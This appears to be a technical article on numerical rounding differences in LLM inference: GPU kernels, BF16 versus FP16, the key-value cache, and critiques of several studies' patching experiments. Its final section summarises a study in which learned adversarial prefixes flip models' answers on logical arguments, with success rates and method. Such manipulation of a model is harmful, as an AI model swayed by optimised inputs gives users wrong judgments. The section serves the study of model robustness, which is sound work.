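The inputs to the first attention layer (layer 0) were identical on all three GPUs, but the H100 used a different attention kernel, so the layer's output there differed from the others by about 0.00000006. This is one unit in the last place (ULP) for an FP32 number between 0.5 and 1. The deviation grew through the residual stream until it cancelled the margin between the two logits. That margin was also tiny, at a single ULP if the logits lay between 32 and 64.

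Such deviations usually reach the output. Across the three models Cooper and colleagues tested, the H100's margins matched another GPU's bit for bit at only 9.6% of positions. But the deviations almost never change a token, and even this flip didn't change the model's final answer.

### Does the error grow with depth?

Du and colleagues measured how numerical deviations grow in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. They ran it in BF16 and FP16 on the same mathematics prompts and compared the activations that produced the first generated token. The relative difference is the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the activation vector.

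| Where they compared the runs | Length of the difference (L2) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 0.002 | 0.39% |
| Before the final output matrix | 0.92 | 1.05% |
| Logits | 4.64 | 0.50% |

The difference between the two runs' activations became over 400 times as long through the layers, but the residual stream also became much longer, so the relative difference grew less than threefold. The activations pointed in almost the same direction throughout, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 (1 means exactly the same direction).

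An error in the residual stream can grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and an error of length 0.1, which is 1%. A layer adds an output of length 10 in the same direction, with its own error of 0.1. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine by Pythagoras' theorem to about 0.14, which is 0.7% of the stream's new length of 20. If the layer instead reproduces the old error exactly, the total is 0.2, or 1% again.

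Normalisation does little to damp this error. Before each attention and feed-forward block, the model rescales the stream to a standard length, which shrinks the error and the stream by the same factor. This removes only the part of the error that lengthens or shortens the stream. For a random error in TinyLlama's 2,048 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√2048, or 2%, of the error's length.

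In the worst case, errors could grow far more. If each of 22 layers increased the relative error by 50%, the total factor would be about 7,500. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derived a worst-case bound for a whole transformer that depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the residual stream grows. Scaling the matrices that write into the stream leaves the bound on the relative error unchanged, as long as the stream grows or shrinks in proportion. Their experiments with GPT-2 agreed with this.

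*TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding mistakes in distributed training, examines BF16 rounding errors in GPT models with up to 128 layers and finds that attention reduces the relative error. A likely reason is that attention averages vectors from many positions, so unrelated errors partly cancel. Text length had almost no effect on the error.

Such cancellation helps less in coarser formats. Du and colleagues estimate that running every linear layer of TinyLlama in FP8, an 8-bit format, would produce a relative deviation from BF16 of about 45%.

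### Which layers decide the flip?

A larger error did not make a flip more likely. In TinyLlama's last layer, the difference between BF16 and FP16 averaged 1.02 for prompts whose texts diverged and 1.14 for those whose texts agreed. The margin separated the two groups far better: it was 0.04 for the prompts that diverged and 5.7 for those that agreed.

Du and colleagues also used activation patching. For 34 flips, they copied the FP16 activation at one point into the BF16 run and let BF16 arithmetic finish the calculation:

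| Where they copied the activation | Share of flips that changed to the FP16 token |
|---|---|
| Input vectors | 29% |
| Any tested layer from 0 to 20 | 29–47% |
| Layer 21, the last | 65% |
| Final normalisation | 71% |

They conclude that the flip arises in the last stages. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a later patch leaves fewer BF16 operations that could undo it. The first row also suggests a high background rate, since copying the input vectors changed 29% of the answers even though the vectors differ only slightly between the formats. Presumably, so many of these decisions were nearly tied that almost any disturbance could change them. Patching in random errors of the same size would measure that background. With 34 flips, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so the variation among the earlier layers may be chance.

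Du and colleagues also estimate that 97.6% of the deviation in the logits comes from the final output matrix, but an experiment in the same paper contradicts this. If the estimate were right, computing that matrix in FP32 at every step would make the shifts about 40 times smaller. Flips become rarer in proportion to the shifts, so the share of diverging texts should have fallen from 59% to about 2%, but it fell only to 40%. Du and colleagues attribute the shortfall to new differences that the recomputation creates at previously safe steps. A simpler explanation is that the earlier layers contribute much more than 2.4%. Rounding the stored weights to two different formats also matters, since 12% of texts diverged even when both runs computed everything in FP32.

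Du and colleagues applied the output matrix to the residual stream after layer 20 and found that the eventual answer already had the highest logit for 90% of the agreeing prompts but only 39% of the diverging ones. In the diverging prompts, no token had a clear lead when the computation reached the last layer, so the margin was small enough for rounding to overturn.

### The key-value cache

In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To process a new token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far. Softmax turns the results into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the corresponding values.

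A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the model can save them in a key-value cache. With 1,000 tokens already written, the cache lets the model process only one new token per step instead of the whole text again. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache takes 136 kilobytes of memory per token for Gemma 3 4B.

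A language model can generate text by caching the keys and values of earlier tokens or by recomputing them at each step. Both methods give the same text in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they can round differently, because a pass over one token often uses different kernels from a pass over 1,000. The cache also preserves rounding errors. If rounding slightly changes the key of the 50th token, the attention computation for every later token uses that altered key.

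### Runs with and without the cache

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared the two methods in FP16 on one H100. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 700 mathematics problems, using greedy decoding and two kinds of random sampling, with five random seeds per problem. This gave 31,500 pairs of texts of up to 128 tokens. The two texts differed in every pair, even with greedy decoding.

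The KL divergence measures the gap between the two runs' next-token probabilities. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, weighted by the first run's. At a value of 0.1, a token the first run favours is typically about 1.1 times as probable there as in the second run, and at a value of 10 it is about 22,000 times as probable. The measured averages were between 10.7 and 12.8.

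Then they compared the activations of the two runs layer by layer, one step after the start of decoding:

| Model | Difference at layer 0 (L2) | Difference at layer 1 (L2) | Cosine similarity at layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.45 | 362 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 902 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0–1.4 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.85 |

In Gemma, the difference stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 through all 26 layers. Chodavarapu and Xu link the jump in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key, so one rounding error affects all of them. That doesn't fit their own description of the models, in which LLaMA-2-7B has no shared keys but shows the largest relative jump (105-fold, against 35-fold for Mistral), while Gemma has shared keys and shows no jump.

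The researchers repeated the comparison in FP32 on 600 problems per model. The KL divergence fell to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ and no token flipped, so they attribute the deviations to FP16 rounding.

To find where the deviation is, researchers copied residual stream activations from the run with the cache into the run without it. Patching one layer removed a median of −0.02% of the KL divergence, which is effectively zero. Patching all layers together increased the divergence by 2.6% to 5.3%. The researchers conclude by elimination that the cache carries the deviation, but acknowledge that patching the cache itself would be better proof.

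### Were the two runs reading the same text?

These differences are far too large to come from rounding alone. In TinyLlama, cosine similarity never fell below 0.9999, even though one of the two runs used BF16, which is less precise than FP16. A similarity of 0.015 means the two activations are practically unrelated, as one would expect if the runs were processing different tokens.

Chodavarapu and Xu report that most flips occurred at the first generated token. They measured the layer differences one step later, when most pairs would probably have been reading different tokens.

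But rounding can't explain such early flips either. The same paper reports that both runs had identical activations after reading the prompt. Identical activations give identical logits, so greedy decoding should choose the same first token. Even if "first" means the first token the model chose using the cache, flips should be rare. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, changing the batch size flipped only about one FP16 decision in 725. For more than half the problems to flip at the same early step, near-ties would have to be hundreds of times more common.

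In the FP16 half of the FP32 test, the same three models had an average KL divergence of only 0.11 to 0.12 and a flip rate of about 1.1%. Dividing the divergence by the flip rate gives 10 to 11 for each model, close to the average divergences in the main experiment. This would happen if the divergence were almost zero while the two runs read the same text and about 10 once they read different texts. The runs would then have read different texts at about 1% of steps in this smaller test and at nearly all steps in the main experiment. The smaller test used 32 tokens instead of 128, but that can't explain the gap if most flips in the main experiment came at the very start.

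Reinforcement learning allows a comparison on identical tokens. An inference engine generates text with a cache, and a training engine scores the finished text in a single pass. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines assign different probabilities to the same token, despite having the same weights, because their kernels, order of addition and precision differ. For Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) reports an absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. The FP16 difference is several thousand times smaller than Chodavarapu and Xu's averages, which are also in nats.

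Even these small differences add up over a long text. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compares the probabilities of whole responses and finds that the mismatch between training and inference grows with response length. The mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

The two runs in the main experiment may also have differed in their implementation. Chodavarapu and Xu wrote their own generation loop, and a wrong position number or attention mask in one run would make the two calculations different even in exact arithmetic. Such mistakes are easy to make. Many layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues ran the model without its cache and ignored the window, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the same as guessing.

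The FP32 result suggests that the test's code had no such fault, since a wrong position number would cause large differences in any format. But the FP16 half of the test didn't reproduce the main result, so the test can't rule out a fault in the main experiment.

A decisive control would feed both runs the same fixed text, token by token, with the main experiment's code, and compare their activations at each position, once in FP16 and once in FP32. If the large differences disappeared, they arose because the runs had different input texts. If they remained in both formats, the implementations differ. Rounding would be the cause only if they remained in FP16 and almost vanished in FP32. When the runs generate their own text, the comparison has to stop at the first differing token, as it did in Cooper and colleagues' measurements.

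### Why the patching result doesn't point to the cache

Chodavarapu and Xu patched the first decoding step and ran each example for up to 32 steps. How to interpret the recovery depends on which steps they measured it at, but neither interpretation supports their conclusion.

If recovery was measured at the patched step, patching all layers should have removed almost the entire difference. The logits depend only on the last layer's residual stream at the current position, so copying that stream also copies the logits, wherever the deviation came from. Qasim and colleagues demonstrated this with two unrelated questions. They asked a model for the capital of Australia, then copied its residual stream at every position of one layer into a run that asked which language people speak in France. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the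 first run. A recovery of −5% at the patched step would therefore suggest an error in the patching code.

If they averaged over all the steps, the recovery would be close to zero even if the residual stream had carried the whole deviation. The run without a cache recomputes everything from the text at each step, so the patch can affect later steps only through the token it helped to choose.

### Swapping the cache

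Du and colleagues patched the cache directly, though they compared BF16 with FP16 instead of runs with and without a cache. For 59 prompts whose texts diverged, they ran TinyLlama in both formats up to the first differing token and then swapped the caches for one step. The BF16 model chose the FP16 run's token in 47.5% of cases when given the FP16 cache, and the FP16 model chose the BF16 run's token in 35.6% when given the BF16 cache. When both formats recomputed the text from scratch, 25 of the 59 flips disappeared.

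This is better evidence that the cache carries part of the deviation, and it agrees with Khan and R's finding that errors in old cache entries can make a recheck unreliable. But many of these decisions were almost exactly tied, so a random disturbance of the cache might also have changed a good share of them, a possibility Du and colleagues didn't test.

Using a cache doesn't always change the text. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on each of six small models, in BF16 on an Apple computer, and the text was identical every time. This result is hard to reconcile with the texts always diverging from the start, but it is weaker evidence against occasional flips. At the BF16 flip rate that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, about 1%, the experiment's 180 token choices would include no flips about 17% of the time.

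Reusing a stored KV cache can leave a model's output unchanged. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), a model that loaded a saved FP16 cache produced the same 24 tokens as one that processed the prompt itself. Compressing the cache to 8-bit integers halved its size, but only 16 of 32 tokens matched.

### An optimised disturbance traced by patching

An optimised change to the input is much larger than a rounding error, so patching can trace it with less risk of picking up chance fluctuations. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, studied such changes in three language models that judged short arguments such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P", which is valid. Chen added a learned prefix before the prompt. This prefix was a short series of vectors optimised to make the model give the wrong answer. The model's weights and the argument stayed the same.

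The learned prefixes flipped 72% to 90% of the targeted correct answers in Qwen3.6-35B, 53% to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B, on arguments that the optimisation had not used, with new wordings or rephrased prompts. As with images, the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. In one Gemma test, learned prefixes flipped more than half of the answers, while random prefixes of the same length and size flipped fewer than 1%.

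The prefixes mostly seem to create a general preference for one answer. Adding 2 to the wrong answer's score without any prefix flipped 75% to 78% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6-35B.

To find where the effect could be interrupted, Chen copied activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it. Let M be the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one. The share of the effect that a patch removes is

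R = (M with prefix − M after patching) / (M with prefix − M without prefix).

Suppose M is −4 without the prefix and +2 with it, and patching lowers it to −2.8. Then R = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8, and the model answers correctly again. The table gives R at the latest layer Chen tested before the final one. Chen did not patch the positions of the prefix itself.

| Model | Layer | All prompt tokens | Only the token where the model answers | Only the argument's tokens |
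|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In two of the models, restoring the answer token had almost no effect, even though only a few layers remained. Those layers could still use the altered keys and values at other positions to reproduce the wrong answer. Patching only the current token can therefore miss causes at other positions, including rounding errors.

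Restoring only the argument's tokens had no effect, so the influence probably comes from other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions, or from several groups of tokens that can each replace the others. Patching the instructions alone would help distinguish these possibilities. The figures may not hold for weaker prefixes or other arguments, because Chen selected prefixes that worked well and each test set contained only six logical forms of the targeted kind.
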